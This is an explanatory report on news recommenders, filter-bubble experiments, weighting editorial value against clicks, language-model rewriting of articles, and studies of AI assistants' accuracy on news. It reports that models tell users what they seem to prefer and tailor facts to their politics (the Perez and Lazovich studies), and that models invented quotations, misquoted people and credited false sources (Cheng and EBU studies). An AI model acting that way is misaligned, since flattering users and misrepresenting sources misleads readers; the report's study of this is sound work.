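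However, the slanted version did not change people's viewing much. Among conservatives, it lowered the liberal share of the videos they chose by 12 percentage points, or about half a video per person, since each participant made at most four choices. Among liberals, the change was about a quarter of a video. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did influence moderates' opinions. So the videos could persuade people, but the difference between the two recommenders was too small to have much effect.

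Two experiments on X did change attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The software moved posts with at least four of these features far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added posts of this kind that agreed with the participant's politics.

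Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. But both 95% confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warmer group), and the final survey came one day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

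In the other experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of political attitudes. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way did not change their political attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

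Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this happened because the algorithm changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts after switching the algorithm off. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and they had chosen it. The algorithm moved people in one political direction, whereas the filter bubbles Pariser described would push left and right further apart.

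### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first, in place of the algorithm | Three months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | Three months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of four suggested videos agree, in place of two | 23 minutes on average | Very small or none |
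| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | Seven days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Seven weeks | None detected |

The starting point probably matters more than the length of the experiment, because one week was enough for an effect on X and three months had none on Facebook. Both Facebook experiments changed the feeds of people who already used the platform and had built up networks of friends and pages there. If an algorithm has its main influence early on, by shaping whom people follow, removing it later will do little. X showed this pattern, but Facebook may not work the same way.

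The experiments also changed different things. Facebook's users saw fewer posts from their own side, whatever the posts were about, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that this difference explains the mixed results, because adjusting the ideological mix often has little effect, while reducing animosity has a measurable one. If that is right, a publisher worried about polarisation should look at how its recommended stories describe opponents as well as how many viewpoints they cover. The expert also warns against generalising from people with highly political feeds during the most heated part of a campaign.

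Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side tend to be stable, while opinions on a current event can change within weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on opinions about current events. If they had measured only polarisation, as many earlier studies did, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

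The Facebook and X results may disagree less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects on Facebook of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people's answers on the thermometer have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that limit is 2.4 degrees, slightly more than the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The Facebook experiment would then not rule out an effect as large as the one on X. However, the best estimates on Facebook were much closer to zero, so the two results still differ.

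### How far this applies to a publisher's site

Vrijenhoek explains that social platforms know a great deal about their users but don't produce the content, while most news organisations control their content but know little about their readers. Many visitors arrive from a search engine, read one article without logging in, and leave. A publisher's recommender can't narrow the news to suit a reader's politics if it can't identify the reader. It also chooses from articles that editors have approved, so it has far less hostile material to promote than X, where such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

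However, the lack of an effect on Facebook doesn't show that a personalised front page is harmless. Only 6.7% of what the median Facebook user saw was news. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues removed about 51 like-minded posts a day from the average participant's feed, and at that rate only three or four of them would have been news. On a news site, every recommendation is for the news organisation's own work, and for a subject such as the library vote, the local paper may be a reader's only source.

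Experiments with news articles are rarer. Ludwig, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Divided by the Algorithm?*, gave 750 people working news recommenders that selected articles by content, with either negative or neutral sentiment. They found only limited evidence of polarisation, though the time people spent with the recommender and its articles seemed to matter. The role of time is difficult to interpret because participants chose how long to read, and people with strong views may read more. These recommenders did not filter by ideology. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, studied ideological filtering in two further experiments in Germany and the United States.

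For most publishers, the more likely danger is that some readers will stop seeing news about public affairs at all. Vrijenhoek notes that news organisations that optimise for engagement may start to recommend too much soft news, such as stories about celebrities or food. A newspaper that never shows a reader the council's decision has failed that reader as a public service, even though the reader sees no opinions about the decision and so isn't in an echo chamber.

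A publisher can test this on its own site by showing a random group of readers the editors' front page for several months and everyone else the personalised one, then comparing how much public-affairs news each group saw and opened. Measuring what appeared on the screen separately from what people clicked would distinguish the recommender's influence from the readers' own taste. The results on X suggest that the publisher should analyse new subscribers separately, since they haven't yet formed habits around the recommender.

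### When a language model writes the answer

Language models add a form of personalisation that none of these experiments tested. Two people who open the same recommended story read the same words, but an AI assistant can give them different accounts of it. Suppose one person has told an assistant that they are campaigning to save the library, and another has said that they want lower council tax. Both ask for a summary of the article on the vote. The campaigner's summary might lead with the librarian's objections and leave out the estimated saving, while the other person's might do the reverse. Both summaries could be faithful, and because both would cite the same article, a study that counted outlets or links would record no difference.

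In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT a user's political affiliation and then asked it about politicians and media organisations. ChatGPT tended to be more positive about left-leaning figures and outlets when the user was left-leaning, and about right-leaning ones when the user was right-leaning. Some answers also included or left out particular facts depending on the user's politics. These results support the claim that personalisation changes what information people see, but the study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and did not test summaries of news articles.

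An assistant may not need to be told someone's politics, because people reveal their opinions in conversation. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models tended to repeat back the answer a user seemed to prefer, which is known as sycophancy. Training could encourage this if people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, much as training a recommender on clicks teaches it to offer more of what people click on. The study used multiple-choice questions, however, so it did not show what happens when a model works from an article. The article might keep the model closer to the facts, or the model might only become more selective about which facts it reports.

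Readers also contribute to the narrowing by how they phrase their questions. Someone who asks "Why is the council destroying our library?" has already taken a side. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that people asked more one-sided questions when searching through conversation with a language model than when using ordinary web search, especially if the model shared their opinion. Self-selection and personalisation are hard to separate here, because the model responds to the person's question and the person then responds to the model. The participants were exploring public controversies rather than following the news, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about news assistants.

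None of these three studies measured what people believed after reading personalised news summaries, so they don't show that assistants create filter bubbles for news. The experiments on social feeds don't rule it out either. Assistants could also broaden the views people see, since a person can ask for the best argument against their own position, which few feeds offer.

Testing whether the summaries differ would take fairly little work. A publisher or researcher could give an assistant 200 articles, request a summary of each for users with opposing politics, and have editors compare which facts and speakers each version kept. They would also need two summaries of each article for the same user, because a model's wording varies between attempts. Only differences larger than that variation would count as personalisation. They should repeat the comparison with the assistant's memory switched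 on, after several conversations in which the user's opinions have come up without being stated as a profile.

Measuring the effect on beliefs would take more people. Researchers would have to randomly assign readers a standard or personalised summary, then question them about the issue some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, similar in size to the shift on X, they would need roughly 1,570 people in each group. They should also ask readers what the article reported, because two readers could keep their opinions of the library closure and still disagree about whether the council expects to save any money.

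## What happens when editorial values and engagement metrics conflict?

Readers click on a story before they read it, so clicks measure the appeal of a headline better than the worth of an article. A reader who learns something useful and a reader who gives up after two sentences each add one click. Stories at the top of the page also get more clicks because of their position. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues warn in *Empowering Editors* that publishers can mistake clicks for satisfaction, and that a recommender with a higher click-through rate does not necessarily earn more. Clicks also leave out people who benefit from a story without opening it, such as taxpayers when a reporter's questions stop the council from wasting money.

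Hartley and Petrucci's *Diversifying for Democracy* cites research which found that the audience data behind recommenders encourage reporters to think in terms of metrics, contrary to the professional norm that market pressure should not decide what they cover.

Publishers can't ignore clicks. An explainer does nothing for public debate if nobody opens it, and on a site funded by advertising, clicks help to pay the journalists. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, estimated what extra clicks were worth to a large German news site that gets about 120 million a month. Personalising one slot on its home page had raised clicks on that slot by 3.75%. The same increase across the site would bring 4.5 million more clicks a month. If each page has two ads, each ad has a 0.35% chance of being clicked, and each ad click earns $0.58, the site would earn an extra $18,270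 a month, against about $7,200 for a data scientist to run the system. That profit is small for one of Germany's largest news outlets, and the estimate assumes that the gain in one slot would hold everywhere.

Publishers that sell subscriptions have another reason to personalise. Norway's Aftenposten reserves some front-page positions for stories that tend to turn visitors into subscribers. According to IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization*, this raised subscriptions by up to 11% in controlled tests.

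### A weighted score or a hard minimum

A publisher that wants both clicks and editorial quality can give each story a combined score:

(1 − w) × click probability + w × editorial value

The weight w runs from 0, where only clicks count, to 1, where only editorial value counts. Swedish Radio's ranking, which ignores audience data, in effect sets w to 1. Suppose a newspaper has three candidates for its top slot:

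| Story | Click probability | Editorial value | Score at w = 0.15 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.220 |
| Crime | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Election explainer | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.220 | 0.300 | 0.420 |

The explainer has 0.6 more editorial value than the crime story and 0.1 less click probability, so it ranks above the crime story when 0.6w > 0.1(1 − w), or w > 1/7 (about 0.14). It ranks above the celebrity story when 0.8w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.2. The explainer then takes the top slot, and 100 of every 1,000 readers who see that slot will open the story there, instead of 300.

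The effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on the scales of click probability and editorial value, so it doesn't necessarily make editorial value a fifth of the decision. Real click rates are often only 2% or 3%. If the three click probabilities were a tenth as large, the explainer would lead at any weight above 0.024. The publisher therefore has to put clicks and editorial value on comparable scales before choosing a weight.

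Under a weighted score, a sufficiently popular story can outrank any story of public importance. If a royal wedding raised the celebrity story's click probability to 0.5, its score at w = 0.25 would be 0.40, and it would return to the top slot, above the explainer. A hard minimum prevents this, for example by requiring at least one of the top three stories to have an editorial value of 0.8 or more, however many clicks are lost.

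But a minimum is crude because it doesn't adjust to the day's news. On a quiet day, no story may qualify, and on a busy day, one important story meets the minimum, so the rule does nothing to promote a second. A weight works better for qualities that come in degrees, such as freshness or local relevance, and a minimum works better for obligations, such as a public broadcaster's duty to tell every voter about an election. Publishers can also use both, with a minimum for a few positions and a weighted score for the rest.

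### An early test at a Dutch newspaper

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, 2020) tried a weighted score at Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper. In discussions with its journalists and developers, the team identified two values it could build into the recommender, freshness and surprise. The team chose freshness because it was easier to implement and less likely to annoy readers. For ten days in late 2019, 1,108 regular readers who had volunteered got either the usual click-trained recommender or a version that gave freshness a weight of 0.5.

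The new version's lists changed more from one update to the next. Its rankings matched what people clicked on slightly less well in two sections of the site and slightly better in a third, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Lu and colleagues conclude that a recommender can include an editorial value without losing accuracy.

That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. Readers of financial news already want the latest stories, so freshness hardly conflicts with clicks. The weight of 0.5 also overstates how much freshness counted. The published formula measures an article's age from the start of the test and uses a logarithm, so a newer article's advantage shrinks as the test goes on. By the tenth day, an article published 24 hours after another would gain only about 0.001 in the combined 0-to-1 score.

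An earlier study at the same newspaper, with 115 users, shows that personalisation can promote more of a publisher's articles overall while offering each reader a smaller share of them. Each reader's top five recommendations covered about 12% of the day's articles, compared with 30% for the editors' highlighted selection, but the recommendations across all readers covered 77%. Even so, readers clicked on a wider range of sections in the month after the recommender was introduced than in the month before. The study had no control group, so a change in the news between July and August could also explain this.

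### An editor against an algorithm

Claussen and colleagues tested a personalised ranking against a human editor's at a German news site. From December 2017 to May 2018, the editor chose and ordered about 80 articles for the home page. On randomly selected visits, an algorithm could replace the fourth story with another article from the page, in the category the reader seemed most likely to click on. The top three stories always stayed where the editor had placed them.

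Across all visits, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor in the fourth slot, but it got about 4% more when Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same reader. The results differ because many people visited only once or twice, and the algorithm had too little data on them. The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm was ahead from about the fifth visit, and after 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks, with little improvement after that.

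The algorithm also needed recent data. In January 2018, a coding error stopped it from receiving new reader data for six days, and its clicks fell to 11% below the editor's. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, such as developments in Germany's coalition talks or Olympic gold medals. In the *Management Science* version of *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

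The experiment mainly compared two ways of getting clicks, because the site's editors watched their traffic figures closely and the categories they favoured for the home page were also the most popular. It therefore can't show what a publisher would lose by ranking stories for public value alone.

One drawback of ranking news for clicks is that it can narrow what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's reading was by squaring the percentage of clicks in each category and adding the results. Someone who reads only sport scores 10,000, and someone who divides their clicks equally among four categories scores 2,500. The algorithm raised this figure by 6% for the fourth slot. The effect grew as people made more visits and was larger for those whose reading was already narrow.

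This is stronger evidence on narrowing than the simulation by Möller and colleagues, because the algorithm learned from real readers' clicks. But it concerns categories such as politics and sport. Someone who reads more politics and less sport also gets a higher score, and a public service editor might welcome that shift.

### Dividing the front page

Many established publishers avoid a direct conflict by giving editors and algorithms different parts of the page. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) calls this "controlled personalization". At VG, a national online newspaper in Norway, editors normally fill the first three rows with important, free news. These rows guarantee a minimum amount of editor-chosen news. An algorithm helps to fill other places with paywalled articles on subjects such as sport, celebrities and consumer advice, which it ranks for each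 reader by how likely they are to sell a subscription.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues analysed how more than 50,000 VG users responded to 272 paywalled articles in June 2023. Readers clicked on 3% of the algorithm's selections and 2% of the editors'. Because these figures are rounded to whole percentages, the algorithm's click rate could be anywhere from almost the same as the editors' to more than double it.

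The editors' selections were more popular overall, averaging a popularity score of 0.37 against the algorithm's 0.22. The editors gave much of their space to a small number of articles, while the algorithm spread its selections more evenly, though both covered a similar range of topics. These results contradict the common picture that algorithms chase popular stories while editors promote neglected ones. However, the articles were not assigned at random. Editors could choose first, and articles may have become popular partly because editors put them on the front page. The comparison also excludes free news, where the editors' public-service choices matter most.

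### World news that readers might not choose

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, tested a value more likely to conflict with readers' habits, a balance between domestic and world news. They used POPROX, a research platform that emails its subscribers a personalised selection of AP stories each day. For five weeks in May and June 2025, they divided 120 American readers at random into three equal groups:

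- The comparison group's top ten stories matched the topics each person had read before.
- A second group's stories also had to match the balance of domestic and world news in AP's output that day.
- A third group got the same balanced selection, but a language model rewrote the headlines and subheadings of some stories that the balance rule had added.

The balanced ranking used a weighted score that combined predicted interest (0.15), the match with the reader's usual topics (0.25), and the balance between domestic and world news (0.6). Sun and colleagues chose the weights by testing 60 random combinations on earlier data.

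The ranking brought readers' newsletters much closer to AP's own balance. The distance between the two, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about 0.06 for the comparison group and 97% lower for the second group. If AP's output were half domestic and half world news, a newsletter with two domestic stories for every world story would have a divergence of 0.06. A 97% reduction would bring that newsletter's split to about 53% domestic and 47% world. The divergence for the stories people clicked on fell almost as much, by 93%.

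The balanced selection did not significantly reduce clicks. Readers in the comparison group had about a 4% chance of clicking on a given story, and the best estimate for readers who received the balanced selection was higher. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. Based on a range calculated from the reported p-value of 0.36, the odds of a click could have changed by anything from a drop of more than a third to more than a tripling. The analysis also covers only the 67 people who clicked on at least one story, so it would exclude any readers who stopped opening the newsletter because of the world news.

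The rewritten headlines did not make people's reading any more balanced. For one of the two kinds, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote a story's headline to mention its connection to something similar the reader had clicked on before. These stories made up 10% of the third group's recommendations, and their odds of a click were about 42% higher than those of stories with the original headline. However, the software chose these stories because they resembled earlier reading, so readers might have clicked on them anyway. Sun and colleagues adjusted for general interest in the topic but not for interest in the particular event.

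If no earlier story was similar enough, the model tried to connect the new one with the reader's favourite topics. One story reported that auroras on Jupiter are hundreds of times brighter than those on Earth. For a reader interested in technology, the model changed the headline to "Jupiter's auroras reveal technological advancements in space imaging" and removed the comparison with Earth from the subheading. The rewritten version is less informative and shifts the focus from the discovery to imaging technology. In an early pilot, the system linked the death of Virginia Giuffre with a change of leadership at the 7-Eleven shop chain, as two stories of "determination". The team then set a stricter threshold for similarity.

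### When a model rewrites the whole article

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had models rewrite entire articles to make them more engaging. They used 13,508 widely shared New York Times articles from January 2019 to May 2021. GPT-4o-mini scored each article from 1 to 10 for how well it would hold readers' attention and for how politically divisive it was. On a sample of about 1,000 articles, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation.

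Each extra point of engagement went with about 1.1 extra points of polarisation, and the relationship hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues compared articles on similar topics. When they asked GPT-4o-mini only to make the articles more engaging, average engagement rose from 7.7 to 9.0 and average polarisation from 5.5 to 5.9. A publisher could therefore make its journalism more divisive just by asking a model to make it more engaging.

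To reduce this side effect, Cheng and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of texts. For each article, there are two rewritten versions and a label that marks one as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes the better version more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with a reference copy of the model. Let A be the logarithm of how many times more probable the better version has become, and let B be the same for the worse version. Training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

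loss = −log σ(β(A − B))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy. The loss falls as the gap between A and B grows, so the model learns to prefer the better version.

Multi-objective DPO adds another goal. Here, the labels mark the more engaging version of each pair as better, and the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ((β(A − B) − wₚ × m) / wₑ)

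The weights for polarisation (wₚ) and engagement (wₑ) add up to 1. The term m measures how much less polarising the more engaging version is than the other, as scored by a model that Cheng and colleagues trained first. If the more engaging version is also more polarising, m is negative.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and training has just started, so A and B are both 0. Ordinary DPO gives every pair a loss of 0.69. With the extra term, a pair whose engaging version is much more polarising (m = −2) has a loss of only 0.13, so the model learns little from it. If the engaging version is much less polarising (m = 2), the loss is 2.13 and the model learns a lot. Training therefore favours ways of being engaging that don't divide readers.

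No choice of weights is correct for every publisher. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Suppose model X scores 8 for engagement and 6 for polarisation, model Y scores 7 and 4, and model Z scores 7 and 5. Z is not on the front, because Y is just as engaging and less polarising. A publisher can rule out Z from the scores alone, but needs editorial judgement to choose between X and Y.

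Cheng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash score the results. They also varied the starting point, using a model that had first learned either to write more engaging versions or to write less polarising ones. The table shows the average change from the original articles:

| Training | Engagement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
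| Both goals, from the engaging model | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Both goals, from the less polarising model | −0.05 | −0.78 |
| Less polarisation only | −3.24 | −3.29 |

Training the engaging model for both goals kept 83% of the gain in engagement with less than half of the rise in polarisation. But polarisation still rose by 0.80, so this didn't preserve the newspaper's original stance. Training the less polarising model for both goals may interest editors more, since it reduced polarisation with almost no average loss of engagement.

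Changing the weights had less effect than changing the starting point. Cheng and colleagues trained nine models with polarisation weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Across that range, polarisation fell by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1, so engagement fell almost two points for each point of reduced polarisation.

All these numbers are ratings. Cheng and colleagues confirmed the main pattern with a second language model and with human raters, but they did not measure whether a newspaper's readers opened or finished the articles. The rewritten articles may therefore be rated more engaging without getting more clicks.

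### Is more engaging text compatible with editorial norms?

One published example shows that an article can lose attributions without its polarisation score changing. The original article reported that Congress lacked coronavirus tests for returning senators while the White House tested its staff regularly. The version from the model trained for both goals had the same polarisation score as the original and a higher engagement score, but it dropped the credit to Politico, which had reported the contrast first. It also reworded the historian Robert Dallek's point about the tension between protecting a president and avoiding special treatment, and presented it as the newspaper's own analysis.

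The version trained only for engagement made a worse mistake when it reworded the Times's paraphrase of Dallek's criticism of Donald Trump and put it in quotation marks. Cheng and colleagues report that they ruled out hallucination as a concern, but a newspaper would have to correct that quotation.

Training can't protect an editorial value that isn't in the loss. A developer could add accuracy and attribution to the loss as weighted terms, but the model could still learn to misquote people if that raised engagement enough. Accuracy and attribution should therefore be minimum requirements, and the software should reject any rewritten article that fails either one, however engaging it is.

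Some ways of making text more engaging are compatible with editorial norms. Cheng and colleagues examined 12 features of articles and found that a strong opening and a clear narrative structure were most closely associated with engagement. Provocative language was associated with more polarisation, and a balanced perspective with less. A model that moves the result of the library vote to the first sentence does what a good subeditor would do, and the encyclopedia editors in the study by Enni and colleagues also wanted the main point first. But if the model calls the vote "a startling revelation", it adds a judgement. The 12 features explained only 16% of the variation in engagement.

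Moving an important story up the page may help it more than rewriting it. In a field experiment with environmental news, *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) found that a more prominent position increased engagement, while automatic rewriting in simpler language had no significant effect. Neither change made readers less satisfied. Moving a story also leaves the journalist's words unchanged, so an editor has nothing new to check.

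Publishers could also ask readers how they want the news presented instead of inferring it from clicks. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, argue that outlets compete for engagement rather than satisfaction, and so fail to supply the news people want. They built an app that lets users choose, for example, how complex an article is or how much opinion it contains, while still covering the same news event. Giving readers this control doesn't remove the conflict with editorial values. A significant fraction of users wanted news that agreed with their politics, and a publisher committed to impartiality would have to decide whether to provide it.

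### When the conflict is real

A publisher may see a conflict between public value and revenue only because it measures the wrong kind of engagement. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) compares visits with subscriptions at a daily newspaper in a large American city. The data cover 605 million article visits from 2020 to 2023 and, according to Price (2026), more than 126,000 articles.

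Non-subscribers could read two to four articles in a 30- or 60-day period before a paywall appeared. The newspaper didn't tell them the limit, so among people with similar reading habits, chance largely determined which article they were trying to open when they reached it. Martin and colleagues compared how often people subscribed with and without a paywall, and used the difference to estimate what readers would pay for each kind of article.

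Visits were spread across all kinds of stories, but subscriptions clustered around subjects such as public health, economics and local politics. Readers were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the average article by a local news reporter as for one by an entertainment reporter. Martin and colleagues calculated that a newspaper maximizing traffic would move staff into entertainment, while one maximizing subscription revenue would move them into local news and business. They also found that measures based on reading time substantially underestimate the value of serious news.

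In the three-story example, 10,000 readers would give the celebrity story 3,000 clicks and the explainer 1,000. If one in 1,000 people who clicked on the celebrity story subscribed, and one in 200 who clicked on the explainer did, the celebrity story would bring in three subscribers and the explainer five, so the explainer would deserve the top slot for commercial reasons alone.

The result may not apply everywhere, because the data come from a single newspaper and include the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to pay for health news. Which articles sell subscriptions also depends on what is behind the paywall. VG makes its most important news free and charges for lighter articles, so an algorithm designed to sell subscriptions there promotes soft news.

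The conflict remains real when a story benefits many people who will neither read it nor pay for it. At the American newspaper, even the sections that earned the most from digital subscriptions did not cover their salary costs. Martin and colleagues estimate that expanding investigative reporting without losing money would take an annual subsidy of about $11,000 for each investigative article, which changing the ranking formula won't provide. The conflict is also real when a site depends on advertising and a popular story displaces an important one, or when an article attracts readers because its language is provocative.

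A publisher can find out which kind of conflict it has by randomly assigning readers to different values of w and running the test long enough to see who stays subscribed. The ranking experiments described here lasted between seven days and about five months, and none reported whether readers cancelled their subscriptions. At the American newspaper, about half of new subscribers stayed for at least a month after their introductory price ended, and just over a quarter were still there six months after it ended, so a test would have to run at least that long. If readers who see more public-affairs news click less but renew just as often, the apparent conflict came from counting clicks. If fewer renew, the editors know how many subscribers the policy loses and can decide whether to accept that.

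## How often do AI systems get the news wrong, and why?

An AI assistant that answers a question about the news has to find sources on the open web and then write from them, and many of its errors begin with the search. When a journalist gives a tool a set of documents to work from, the errors come mostly from how the tool words what it has read.

### What journalists found in assistants' answers

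Journalists at 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries assessed AI assistants' answers in 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialisation.

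They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common significant issue. They affected 31% of answers and included links to pages that did not contain the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
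| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure considerably. The other three assistants together had a significant issue in 34% of answers. Significant accuracy issues were about equally common in all four, at 18% to 22%. Gemini stood out because 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page, and 54% made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check. For example, it credited a list of causes of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but the five links below the list all led elsewhere. The EBU suspects that this happened because the prompts asked for a broadcaster's sources, and Gemini named the broadcaster without finding its articles. If so, people who ask the same questions without that request would see fewer false credits than the study found.

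The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed subjects, where readers most need news organisations. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 46% about why the United States bombed Yemen. Only 9% of answers had one when the question was how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup, which an encyclopedia can answer.

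Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% also had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The leader had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is much the same, but a newspaper that printed Perplexity's version in quotation marks would have to correct it. Perplexity also appears to have invented two other quotations in the same answer.

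The journalists who rated the answers work for organisations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their content, and deciding what counts as "significant" requires judgement. Their ratings of context and tone may therefore be harsh. But anybody can verify many of the factual errors. For instance, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

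The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is small enough to be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, so the comparison may understate how much the products improved.

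### Questions about the same day's news

Newer systems did much better on a narrower task. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on events that the BBC had reported within about the past day. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as the city chosen for a round of peace talks.

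Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also generated the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little.

Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a chatbot that finds only part of the story can rule out some of the five options. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day's questions without the options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, and the strongest models' by 11 to 13. The lower figures are closer to the accuracy people get when they use an assistant, because they ask questions without listing possible answers.

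The BBC is also an easier test for AI systems in one respect, because search engines index its articles well and other outlets often report the same facts, whereas a local paper's account of a council meeting may be the only one. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person with a search engine and a few minutes would have done better.

### How 90% correct and 45% flawed can both be true

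The two studies disagree much less than their headline figures suggest. The EBU's 45% counts every answer that failed any of five criteria, whereas Suzgun and colleagues gave full marks for a correct fact even if the chatbot cited nothing. On accuracy alone, 80% of the answers in the EBU study had no significant problem, and Suzgun and colleagues marked 71% of free answers correct. The questions and the marking differed, so this doesn't mean that the 2025 assistants were more accurate than the 2026 ones.

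Failure rates can be much higher when a test combines several criteria. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a test by Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, because they make more claims. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues gave 3,135 prompts about politics and current affairs to four models available in May 2026, all with web search. Software split each answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge checked them.

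| Model | Checkable claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.1% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.3% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.6% | 42.9% |

If an answer makes n claims and each has the same independent chance p of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is:

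1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a Claude answer with 17 claims and a 4.3% error rate per claim would have a 53% chance of containing at least one false claim. The actual figure is 41%, because false claims tend to occur together in the same answers. A smaller share of Grok's claims were false than Claude's, but its answers were longer, so a slightly larger share of them contained an error.

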